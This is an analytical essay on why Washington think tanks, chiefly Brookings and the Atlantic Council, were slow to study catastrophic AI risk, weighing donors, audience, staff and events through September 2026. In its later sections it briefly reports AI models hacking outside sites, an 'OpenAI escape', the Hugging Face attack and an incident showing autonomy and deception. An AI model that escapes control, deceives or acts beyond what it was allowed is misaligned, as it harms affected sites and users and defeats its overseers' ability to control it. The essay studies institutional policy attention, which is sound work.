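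Donors therefore probably mattered most through the programs they chose to pay for. Ford and the State Department paid for work on labor and trustworthy AI, while the large grants for catastrophic risk went to CSET, RAND and CNAS. Yet the Wilson Center, also a generalist think tank, got money for AI seminars from a funder worried about advanced AI. Brookings could presumably have applied for a similar grant, but there is no public record of whether it did.

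## The explanation from audience and usefulness

Donors pay a think tank partly because officials listen to it, so officials' wishes can shape its agenda even where no donor has a preference. Officials mostly want advice they can use soon. In 2021 a civil servant could do something about a biased hiring program or a shipment of chips, but would have struggled to know what to do about an AI system that nobody could control. Scholars at Brookings and the Atlantic Council may have left that subject alone because they couldn't see who would use the work, whatever they thought of the danger.

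### How a think tank earns influence

The sociologist Thomas Medvetz, in *Think Tanks and the Rise of Savvy Policy Entrepreneurs*, places American think tanks in the gaps between established institutions such as universities, parties and government agencies. They need academic standing to make their work believable and, at the same time, access to politicians to get it used, journalists to spread it and donors to pay for it. The last three reinforce each other, since an expert with friends in Congress is easier to put on television, and television helps with fundraising. Academic standing is harder to combine with the rest because careful research is slow and rarely makes news.

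Medvetz found that experts had to guess months ahead which issues would become "hot". After the September 11 attacks, many dropped their projects and proposed terrorism studies. He gives this as an example of competing for money, but officials also wanted terrorism studies then, so it is hard to tell whether the experts were responding to funders or to officials.

Brookings learned to court the press fairly late. Columbia Journalism Review's *Think Tanks in America*, a review of Medvetz's book, describes how Brookings scholars went from distrusting the media to appearing on public television's NewsHour more than those of any other policy group. Medvetz concluded that the need for recognition, money and coverage limits a think tank's capacity "to challenge the unspoken premises of policy debate", according to On Think Tanks' *Book Review* (2014). This can happen without anyone ordering it.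 One such premise in 2021 was that AI is a tool and that whoever owns it controls it.

The Atlantic Council's first technology commission shows how one project can earn all four kinds of credit. According to the Atlantic Council (2021), two senators and two representatives served as honorary co-chairs. Amazon's cloud business and Accenture Federal Services, whose chief executive was also a co-chair, paid for the work. The commissioners included the internet pioneer Vint Cerf and the president of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute. David Bray, the commission's director, described its report as a consensus on "practical steps forward for Congress" and others. *Commission on the Geopolitical Impacts of New Technologies and Data* (2021) promised "practical, implementable recommendations". The Atlantic Council later announced that the report had been hand-delivered to President Biden and Speaker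 Nancy Pelosi.

The commission's work was still useful in September 2025, when Bray (2025) attached material from it to his testimony for a House hearing. He also attached an article whose title says that AI and synthetic biology "Are Not Harbingers of Doom".

Close ties to officials may not always help a think tank, though. *Organizing at the nexus of business, government, media and science* (2015) followed about 700 American think tanks and counted their mentions in congressional hearings, the *New York Times* and Fox News. It predicted that sharing board members with government, universities, business or the media would help a think tank's visibility up to a point and then hurt it. The results only partly supported this. For government ties, the evidence was strongest in *New York Times* coverage, so an institute that moves too close to officials may lose some of its standing with journalists.

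### When an idea can become policy

In 1984 the political scientist John Kingdon published a theory of how subjects get onto a government's agenda. Brookings recently issued a guide to it for policymakers, by Signé (2026), in *From agenda setting to policy adoption*. In Kingdon's theory, three things develop more or less separately:

- a problem, which officials come to recognize through a crisis, a worsening statistic or complaints about an existing program;
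- a remedy, which specialists work out, often long before anyone asks for it;
- a political moment, which depends on elections, interest groups and the public mood.

Policy changes when all three streams meet in a brief "policy window", which a crisis or a policy entrepreneur can open. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, defines a policy entrepreneur as someone who invests considerable time, energy and resources in promoting a change. Kingdon also held that a remedy has to be technically feasible, fit prevailing values and cost an acceptable amount.

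A think tank can prepare a remedy for a problem that officials already recognize, even though it can't produce an election or a crisis. This is easiest when an agency is in charge of the harm, because it has the staff and the duty to respond. An existing statute also helps, because a lawyer can draft an amendment to it. A foreign rival is even more convenient, because naming one supplies the problem and much of the political opportunity to act, and both parties can join in. An institute that followed this approach would publish on discrimination and on China, and its scholars wouldn't need an opinion about whether AI might one day be catastrophic.

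### Three problems in 2021

The table compares what a scholar could have offered officials on three AI problems in 2021.

| | Algorithmic hiring bias | Chip exports to China | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible agency | Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), Labor Department | Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security | None; NIST was starting on voluntary guidance about AI risk |
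| Legal tool | Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | None written for the purpose |
| Interested committee | House Education and Labor; Senate Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions | House Foreign Affairs; Senate Banking | None in particular; House Science and Senate Commerce oversaw NIST |
| Measurable result | Ratio of selection rates between groups | Licenses refused; China's lag in chip generations | No accepted test |

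Hiring bias is the easiest AI harm to work on. Brookings' *New White House guidance downplays important AI harms*, from December 2020, matched AI's harms with federal agencies. The EEOC and the Labor Department would have to look at hiring tools, the Food and Drug Administration at medical devices, and the Transportation Department at self-driving cars. Hiring bias can also be measured. Suppose a hiring program passes 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women. The women's rate is 60 percent of the men's, and federal guidelines from 1978 generally treat anything below 80 percent as evidence of discrimination. A scholar can propose that employers report this ratio, and an official can check whether it improves.

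Chip exports were nearly as convenient a topic, because the Commerce Department already issued export licenses and the National Security Commission on AI had just recommended which chipmaking machines to keep from China. Representative Michael McCaul, an honorary co-chair of the Atlantic Council's commission, was the senior Republican on the House committee that oversees export controls.

For loss of control, a scholar would have had to start by explaining whose job it was. The White House had more or less said that it was nobody's. In October 2016, under President Obama, the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) gave the government's assessment of fears about superintelligent machines. They "should have little impact on current policy", in the words quoted in MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016).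 (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that works on the control of advanced AI.)

Four years later, President Trump's budget director gave agencies more detailed instructions in *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Vought, 2020). The guidance covered only "narrow" AI, which learns to do specialized tasks. Vought favored rules aimed at "specific and identifiable risks" and told agencies to avoid a precautionary approach that held AI to an impossibly high standard. An official who wanted to act on loss of control in 2021 would have found some discouragement in this guidance and no support.

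The Brookings article of December 2020 responded to Vought's memo. It criticized him for playing down discrimination, surveillance and the loss of legal recourse, but called the memo's scope reasonable and did not mention that the memo covered only narrow AI. Even a critic of the government therefore used the government's definition of the subject. Medvetz would expect roughly this, although someone who sincerely thought general AI was decades away would have written the same article.

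### What officials wanted to hear

People who deal with officials have openly described what those officials respond to. "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," Samm Sacks told Transformer, calling this an open secret in Washington. Sacks, who had spoken at Brookings' July 2023 webinar, is a critic of the idea of an AI race and so had a reason to exaggerate. But Matt Sheehan and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment have also written that one of the questions officials ask them most is who is winning the AI race. They answered that AI itself is winning and that nobody is close to ready for it.

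That answer suggests a limit to the explanation. If officials will listen to any argument that involves China, a scholar who fears a catastrophe can connect it to China, as some of the people behind the chip controls apparently did. The audience's tastes would then affect how scholars present a danger more than whether they study it.

MacCarthy wrote for Brookings in July 2025 that policymakers were "inclined to dismiss" concerns about existential risk "as overblown and speculative." He noted that they had moved away from the subject at the Paris summit that February, and he thought this was "all to the good" given shrinking resources. His account of the policymakers' mood is credible, but he shared their view, so his remark doesn't show that he wrote to please anyone.

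Legislators also served as honorary co-chairs of the Atlantic Council's commissions, and Representative Suzan DelBene did so for both. In June 2021 the Atlantic Council published her comments on technology that promotes civil rights and liberties. On the same day it published comments by Senator Mark Warner, another honorary co-chair, on partnerships to compete with China. Between them, the two had asked for work on present harms and on great-power competition. For the second commission, Kempe promised "actionable strategies", according to the Atlantic Council, and Representative Jay Obernolte wanted it to strengthen American competitiveness. A commission would hesitate to give its honorary co-chairs a report they couldn't use, even though they don't write it.

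Systematic evidence fits the Atlantic Council better than Brookings. *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (Schiff 2023) applied Kingdon's theory to 63 federal documents on AI strategy from 2016 to 2020. The events and statistics that officials cited as reasons to act were overwhelmingly economic or geopolitical. Officials mentioned ethics surprisingly often, but their general statements about it frequently led to no specific policy. They also tended to justify ethical measures by their economic benefits, for example by arguing that trustworthy AI would attract more customers. The Atlantic Council's second commission defended safety testing in the same way.

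So a Brookings scholar who wrote about discrimination in those years wasn't simply writing what the federal government had asked for. The wish to be useful explains why the scholar named an agency and a remedy better than it explains why the scholar chose the subject.

State legislators seem to have been more open-minded. In late 2021, researchers working with an AI think tank emailed more than 7,300 state legislative offices about AI policy, according to *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*. Some of the emails told a story and others offered expert information. LSE's *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024) reports that messages about economic competitiveness and about ethical harm drew equal interest from both parties. But engaging with an email commits a legislator to very little, and neither message was about losing control of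 AI, so the study doesn't show how legislators would have reacted to that concern.

### Officials' alarm in 2023

By the middle of 2023, officials no longer seemed to need persuading to take existential risk from AI seriously. Michael Frank of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another generalist think tank in Washington, wrote in *Managing Existential Risk from AI without Undercutting Innovation* that the risk had "captivated policymakers" around the world and in both American parties. If he was right, institutes that wanted to please officials should have taken up the subject quickly. Brookings held its webinar on frontier AI that September, with a member of Congress as the main speaker, but did not follow it with a program.

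Frank's evidence only weakly supported his claim. He pointed to the senators working on AI with the majority leader, Chuck Schumer. One of them was Todd Young, who two years later joined the Atlantic Council's commission hoping to beat China. Frank also quoted Darrell West of Brookings, who had been surprised by bipartisan calls for tougher regulation at a Senate hearing that May. But West was describing guardrails for "basic human values", a phrase that could mean almost anything. The security goal in Schumer's framework covered misuse by bad actors and disruption to jobs, and none of the framework's four goals mentioned extinction.

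Still, officials really were frightened of AI in a general way for a year or two, and some of them feared extinction. The R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025) called the debate of May 2023 "far more fear-based" than the one two years later. R Street dislikes heavy regulation and may have been glad to describe those who support it as frightened, but the contrast matches MacCarthy's account of how officials' interest faded.

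One reply is that institutes follow their audience with a delay. A research program needs a grant, a director and staff, and Brookings took fifteen months just to name a new head for its AI initiative after Meserole left. A program conceived in the summer of 2023 might have published its first serious work in early 2025, as governments meeting in Paris were turning to other subjects. This delay could plausibly explain the lack of research programs, but it doesn't excuse the lack of shorter pieces, which the Atlantic Council showed in September 2026 that it could produce within two days.

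Accepting this reply also means conceding a good deal. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) point out that specialists may need to prepare solutions in advance, because officials' attention often moves to another problem before anyone can consider remedies from scratch. On Kingdon's own theory, an institute that wanted to be useful in 2023 should have been working on loss of control in 2021, when nobody was asking about it. Frank admitted that there was "a dearth of mature ideas for limiting extinction risk", as one would expect if most institutes had waited.

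The delay was much shorter in April 2026, when Kempe's column on Mythos appeared within weeks of the central bankers' visit. He might have written it anyway, since the model was in the news, but he cited the bankers' private worries. The column is the best direct evidence that an audience changed what either institute wrote about AI.

### Usefulness as a duty

Many of these scholars would say that being useful is their job, so this explanation need not be an accusation that they were chasing invitations. Think tanks are tax-exempt because they are supposed to benefit the public, and the public gets little from a paper that no official can act on. Signé warns that when governments manage their agendas badly, critical problems go unaddressed while minor ones consume resources. In 2021, a paper that the EEOC could use could have helped someone whom a biased program had rejected for a job, while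 a paper on loss of control that addressed no agency and proposed no rule might have helped nobody.

Even Medvetz, who is critical of think tanks overall, grants part of this. He told Bruckner (2015), in *The Think Tank Scholar*, that explaining complex issues to the public and to decision-makers was valuable, and he named Brookings as one of the few think tanks that could do it without becoming a disguised lobby. He also saw value in getting new issues onto the agenda, but he thought this required scholars to be willing "to not be relevant today" so that they could be relevant later.

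The defense is a convincing reason to do a lot of work on hiring bias, but not as convincing a reason to do almost none on loss of control, because it depends on the existing list of agencies and laws staying fixed. Brookings' own history suggests that scholars can help create new ones. Scholars in the 1910s wrote about a national budget when no federal agency was responsible for one. A Brookings scholar drafted the bill for the Budget and Accounting Act of 1921, which created the Bureau of the Budget. That bureau later became the Office of Management and Budget, from which Vought sent his memo on AI.

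An empty column in the table can therefore be a reason to propose something. Korinek did so in a December 2021 article calling for an AI agency. The proposal was practical in the way Brookings asks of its scholars, because it specified an institution and the job it would do. Congress had no particular reason to read the article that winter, which may be why so few of his colleagues wrote anything similar.

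## Testing the explanations against other institutes and against timing

The records of Brookings and the Atlantic Council aren't enough to separate the four explanations, because judgment, training, donors and audience mostly favored the same subjects at both institutes. Other institutes had different staff and donors but advised the same officials, which makes them a useful comparison. Dates are also useful, since a cause has to come before its effect.

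The explanations predict different things:

- If scholars judged the evidence soundly, institutes should mostly have agreed, whoever worked there or paid the bills. They should also have written more about catastrophe soon after strong new evidence appeared.
- If staff backgrounds mattered most, institutes that employed people familiar with AI safety should have taken up the subject first, and an institute should have changed after hiring someone new.
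- If donors mattered most, the work should have followed the safety grants.
- If usefulness mattered most, institutes with the same audience should have resembled each other, and they should have moved when officials did.

These predictions are loose. Sensible people can disagree about the same evidence, and a grant can take two years to become a report.

### What Washington had heard by 2015

Ignorance of the warnings about superintelligent AI is a weak explanation for any institute's position, because a Washington think tank was already discussing them in 2015. On 30 June that year, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), which promotes new technology, held an event on superintelligent computers. According to ITIF's *Will Super Intelligent Computers Become an Existential Threat to Humanity?*, Nate Soares, who ran MIRI, warned that AI could be catastrophic for the human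 race if people handled it badly. Stuart Russell, a leading AI professor at Berkeley, expected trouble in building human values into machines, partly because people don't agree on what those values are. The panelists guessed that superhuman machines might arrive in anywhere from 5 to 150 years.

ITIF's president, Robert Atkinson, agreed that work on safety should already be under way, but he worried that "doomsday scenarios" could cut off research funding or cause a backlash that stopped progress. This was nearly three years before West and Allen published their overview of AI for Brookings, so any technology scholar in Washington could have taken up the subject by then.

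### CNAS, RAND and CSET

The Center for a New American Security had published a full report, *Catalyzing Crisis*, by June 2024. In it, Drexel and Withers complained that public debate had split between the harms AI was already doing and arguments about extinction, so people overlooked the large disasters in between. They gave three reasons for officials to concentrate on catastrophic rather than existential risk: catastrophes were less speculative, the capabilities that could cause them were closer to development, and many of them were new versions of dangers the government already treated as priorities, such as biological attacks, nuclear escalation and financial meltdowns.

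They wanted federal agencies to focus most on biosecurity, cybersecurity, finance, nuclear command and control, and critical infrastructure. They also listed loss of control, but as one of several technical problems, along with others such as a system's vulnerability to deliberate manipulation.

Drexel and Withers admitted that AI did not yet significantly change the risk in any one of these areas, at least not obviously. A skeptic at Brookings could have said the same but would have concluded that there was time to work on other things, while Drexel and Withers concluded that there was time to prepare. Much of the disagreement between institutes was therefore about how to act on weak evidence, and better evidence alone would not have settled it.

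They also tied the subject to CNAS's existing work. They thought AI catastrophes were especially likely to start in China, because the Communist Party was in a hurry, handled crises badly and censored news of accidents. Drexel specializes in competition between the United States and China. The following April, CNAS (2025) complained that China had pioneered AI for authoritarian rule while democracies lacked a clear vision of their own. An institute could evidently write about both rivalry and catastrophe, so the Atlantic Council's mission doesn't explain why it waited until 2026 to do so.

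RAND, a much larger research organization, created a whole initiative on the geopolitics of AGI. The 2025 collection from Perry World House and RAND is notable for how little its contributors agreed:

- Sarah Kreps thought the main danger was a long, confusing period before AGI, in which governments might misjudge each other. A faster and more open race could therefore be safer.
- Miles Brundage thought the race was already making companies cut corners, and forecast that AI would be able to do most economically valuable computer work by 2027.
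- James Fearon doubted that AGI would let any country escape nuclear retaliation. He was more worried that it would put weapons of mass destruction within reach of small groups.
- Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe thought ordinary arms control would fail, because inspectors can't easily tell military AI from civilian AI. They proposed a cartel of leading states and companies that would enforce visible differences between the two.

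Open Philanthropy and other safety donors supported the initiative, but one of the papers they helped pay for recommended going faster. They seem to have funded attention to AGI and left the conclusions to the authors. RAND's work also overlaps with the rivalry view. A RAND paper on resilience treats preparation for AI risk as a way for a country to gain an advantage over others.

Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a less fair comparison, since its founders set it up to study new technology and a safety funder paid for it. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) quotes CSET's executive director, the former OpenAI board member Helen Toner, who called the Hugging Face attack "by far the most visceral evidence" of what losing control could look like. Her advice addressed both the danger and the rivalry, since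 she thought Americans could influence China a great deal just by showing honestly what they were seeing and doing about it.

### CSIS against itself, and Carnegie

Two scholars at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) reached opposite conclusions for the same audience. In 2023, Michael Frank argued that Congress should start with existential risk. He thought there was bipartisan interest, and he gave two other reasons. First, a small chance of extinction deserves some effort, and he pointed out that NASA was spending $150 million a year on finding and tracking large asteroids. Second, starting with the worst harms would guard against overregulation, because Congress could then tailor its approach to lesser harms as needed. He proposed modest remedies, such as a chief AI safety officer at large companies and safety certificates for people working on AGI, much like those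 for laboratories that handle dangerous germs.

James Lewis, a senior vice president at CSIS who ran its technology program, called the idea that AI poses an existential threat "nonsense with no basis in fact." In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, he compared it with earlier panics about famine, overpopulation and peak oil. He thought only nuclear weapons had ever posed such a threat, and that films about them had taught people to expect doom from science.

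The list of false alarms doesn't prove much. Those predictions failed for reasons to do with crops and oil wells, and Lewis accepted that one technology could have destroyed societies. He wasn't arguing for a focus on present harms either. He called the many norms for responsible AI unnecessary at best, and thought fears of mass unemployment would prove as wrong as they had since the Luddites. He wanted officials to work on sharing out the new wealth and easing people into new jobs.

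CSIS was still uncommitted in mid-2026. Its newsletter *Between Acceleration and P(Doom)* rejected both "unbounded acceleration" and "civilizational risk" because both assume that AI arrives everywhere at once. The newsletter described AI as spreading unevenly and asked instead who would gain.

Carnegie's warning about superintelligence hype is hard to explain by staff backgrounds, because O'Shaughnessy, who wrote it, had a technical background in machine learning. He drew on that background to argue that the trend toward better models might not last, since data and computing power were getting expensive and existing methods still generated false claims about basic facts. He also complained that the voluntary commitments the White House negotiated with AI companies in 2023 applied only to models more powerful than any then in existence, so the companies escaped scrutiny of the products they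 were selling.

His other concern was that once officials treat AI as a matter of controlling a superintelligence, they discuss it in places like the National Security Council and the G7, where civil rights groups are not represented. He also feared that belief in an imminent superintelligence could push Washington toward harsher chip controls on China. Some people did later argue for the controls on those grounds, so that prediction has held up better than his technical forecast.

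### Which factor separates them

Audience is the weakest explanation for the differences between these institutes. CNAS, RAND, CSIS and Carnegie all wanted the attention of much the same officials, yet they disagreed with each other and sometimes internally. Technical training is only a slightly better explanation, because a China specialist co-wrote the CNAS report and a machine learning specialist wrote Carnegie's warning.

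The institutes seem to divide best by whether they had a group dedicated to studying the dangers of advanced AI. RAND had its AGI initiative, and CNAS had one on AI safety and stability, where Withers worked. Without such a group, the subject depended on individuals, such as Korinek at Brookings and Frank at CSIS, and one colleague's skepticism could easily offset one author's concern.

This factor isn't independent of the others. Safety donors helped pay for the work at RAND, CNAS and CSET, and Matheny, who was already worried about existential risk, led two of the three. Because staff, money and purpose arrived together, the comparison can't show which came first or whether one alone would have been enough. It does suggest that staff and donors together explain who published what better than either audience or sound judgment does.

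A defender of Brookings could reply that a group hired to study AI catastrophes will write about them whether or not they deserve attention. That's correct, so the comparison explains where the attention came from but doesn't show how much of it was justified.

The Council on Foreign Relations, a generalist institute, is a partial exception because it published on loss of control before the Hugging Face attack. *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control* argued that Washington was years away from agreeing on what to do and that avoiding a disaster would require "unprecedented cooperation." By June 2026 the institute had also published *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, which warned that self-improving systems might talk to each other in ways nobody could follow. So an institute much like the Atlantic Council could take up the subject somewhat earlier.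 But these were articles, which need far less money and staff than a program.

### What changed, and when

The table lists the shifts at the two institutes alongside their possible causes. "Unknown" under money means that the institutes' published donor lists aren't enough to tell whether money played a part in that period.

| Period | The two institutes | Events | Staff | Money | Officials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
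| 2022 | Brookings co-hosts a conference on advanced AI | ChatGPT (November) | Korinek also works for the Centre for the Governance of AI | Open Philanthropy funds the Centre | Chip controls; AI Bill of Rights |
| 2023 | Brookings holds its frontier AI webinar (September) | Extinction statement (May) | Meserole leaves Brookings (October) | Meta gives the Atlantic Council at least $1 million | Senate hearing (May); Schumer's framework (June); Bletchley summit (November) |
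| 2024 | No clear shift | Amodei and Aschenbrenner argue for an American lead | Brookings' AI initiative awaits a new director | No relevant change known | Federal AI Safety Institute; congressional advisers urge a race to AGI |
| 2025 | MacCarthy puts urgent harms first (July); Kempe urges America to win the race (November) | METR's time horizons (March) | Tabassi joins Brookings (March) | Ford funds Brookings on AI and labor; Coefficient Giving gives the Atlantic Council at least $1 million | Paris summit turns from safety (February); AI Action Plan (July) |
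| April–June 2026 | Kempe warns about Mythos (April); the Atlantic Council's commission reports (June) | Anthropic restricts Mythos | No relevant change known | Unknown | Central bankers raise Mythos; Commerce Department forces two models offline |
| July–August 2026 | No clear shift | Hugging Face attack; open letter from AI company employees | No relevant change known | Unknown | State attorneys general investigate OpenAI |
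| September 2026 | Both take up the danger to humanity | Coxon's resignation; Amodei's essay | No relevant change known | Unknown | Treasury secretary rejects a pause; plans for talks with China |

Staff changes don't line up with the shifts, and Brookings changed in September 2026 with the same people it had in August.

The funding explanation fits the timing of one shift, but it doesn't fit the substance very well. Coefficient Giving's gift to the Atlantic Council came before Kempe warned about Mythos, but Kempe was still urging America to win the AI race late in the year the gift arrived.

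Official demand predicts the timing of the institutes' work less well than the explanation from usefulness implies. Official interest was high in 2023, but Brookings held only one webinar. Interest was high again in June 2026, and this time the government acted. Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026) recounts that the Commerce Department made Anthropic take its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models offline. The White House had also built a voluntary scheme that gave it up to 30 days of early access to new models. An institute that followed officials closely would have turned to the dangers of frontier AI that month, but in July the Atlantic Council wrote about the uncertainty for business. On 8 September, days before both institutes changed, Treasury Secretary Bessent said the United States couldn't pause because China wouldn't.

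Events are the explanation that fits best, but there were two separate sets of them. The best new evidence of danger came in the summer. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had hacked outside sites. Britain's AI Security Institute said of an incident affecting users of GitHub, a platform for storing code, that it had never seen risks from autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting, according to Fortune (2026). Amodei published his essay on 12 September, at least six weeks after the July disclosures.

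Several other institutes responded to the summer's events in those weeks. On 6 August, the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) placed three of the summer's incidents at Level 2 on its own scale of loss of control. The next day the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington institute, carried The National Interest's *When It Comes to AI, Why Is ‘Out of Control’ the Goal?* (2026), which complained that barely anyone had treated the OpenAI escape as a scandal. In response to the July letter in which more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked Washington to prepare for slowing automated AI research, the Institute for Progress (IFP) recommended, among other things, that the United States and China write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities.

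Brookings and the Atlantic Council mostly waited for Amodei before responding. The Atlantic Council then responded in less than two days. Brookings had released its podcast on slowing down by 21 September and, according to Brookings, its collection by the 24th. If new evidence had been enough to move them, they would have responded in August.

The delay has innocent explanations. METR and Redwood Research published their detailed account of the Hugging Face attack only in August, when much of Washington is on vacation. Amodei's essay was also some evidence in itself, because he can see models that outsiders can't. The Institute for Security and Technology could rate the incidents quickly because it had already worked out a scale for *AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026), published in February. A slow response may therefore reflect what an institute had ready more than what its scholars believed.

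### The same month elsewhere

Other generalist institutes also shifted in September. On September 15, the Council on Foreign Relations published Connor Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, which attributed the change in public opinion to the Hugging Face attack, an Anthropic report on users who had tried to get help with research that could lead to bioweapons, and the steady accumulation of warnings and personal experience. Martin, too, came to the subject from another field, having worked on the security of foreign investment at the Treasury.

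The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, seems to have finished its report just before Amodei's essay, since it discusses the employees' letter and Bessent's remark of 8 September. It was responding to a planned meeting between American and Chinese officials, and gave them five things to agree on:

1. an emergency line for urgent AI safety problems;
2. a definition of a "genuine security threat", as distinct from commercial competition;
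3. a regular working group on slowing the frontier;
4. a joint declaration that research on alignment and control should be public;
5. a statement from the two presidents.

The Center for American Progress also argued that Beijing could take part out of self-interest, because a rogue AI that caused chaos across China would threaten the party's hold on power. The report presents loss of control exactly as Kingdon's theory recommends, with a recognized problem, ready remedies and a scheduled occasion to act. The Center's wish to be useful shaped the report but didn't keep it from addressing loss of control.

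In London, Chatham House's *Is AI really getting out of control?* (Krasodomski, 2026) advised taking Anthropic's warning seriously, but "not as cover for entrenching US labs or escalating rivalry with Beijing." Chatham House also released a podcast, *Artificial Intelligence, Real Fears* (Maddox, 2026), on whether it was time to slow down. China's state-backed Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook", according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI as ‘Cold War’* (2026).

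In March, Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) had already examined how a crisis could bring governments together, with a chapter of recommendations for preparing for one. RUSI, another British institute, had gone further before September, though only through a guest author. In *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, a former defence secretary who had long considered nuclear war the greatest threat to humanity argued for prohibiting superintelligence.

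When institutes in two countries, with different staff and donors, turn to the same subject within a few weeks, they are probably responding to something they all saw, so a new grant or director is an unlikely explanation for the interest in September. It is still unclear whether scholars were responding to the danger or to the headlines, because the two arrived together. One way to tell is to see whether the interest lasts. Three months later, Chatham House was still publishing on the subject. Its *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski 2026) discusses using Britain's G20 presidency to get international guardrails against loss of control. Wheeler's October article for Brookings also shows continued interest, but over a shorter period.

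### Evidence that would decide more

Fifteen institutes are enough to refute simple claims. O'Shaughnessy is one counterexample to the idea that technical training produces alarm, and the two CSIS authors show that an audience doesn't determine a conclusion. The shift in September 2026 shows that an institute can change its emphasis without changing its staff. But fifteen cases are too few to measure how much each factor contributed, especially when safety funding, interested staff and dedicated programs often occur at the same institutes. The sample is also skewed, because institutes that never wrote about AI catastrophes are easy to miss.

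Internal funding proposals would help most. If Brookings asked a safety funder to support a program on frontier AI and got nothing, donors explain much of the gap. If it never asked, the reason lies with its scholars or managers, and minutes of the meetings where they chose what to request might show which. Rejected drafts and event proposals would help test for self-censorship. An editor's note calling a draft "too speculative" would point to a judgment about the evidence, while "nobody on the Hill will read this" would point to concern about the audience. If there were no such drafts or proposals, that would mean nobody had tried to publish or hold events on the subject.

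Researchers could do a full count of publications without anyone's permission. They would have to collect everything that twenty or thirty institutes published on AI from 2015 onward, including those that ignored catastrophe, and have readers who don't know the author or institute sort each piece by its contents. Weekly figures for the summer of 2026 would be particularly useful. A rise in pieces about catastrophe in late July or August would favor the view that scholars followed the evidence, while no rise until 12 September would suggest that they were waiting for someone famous to raise the subject first.
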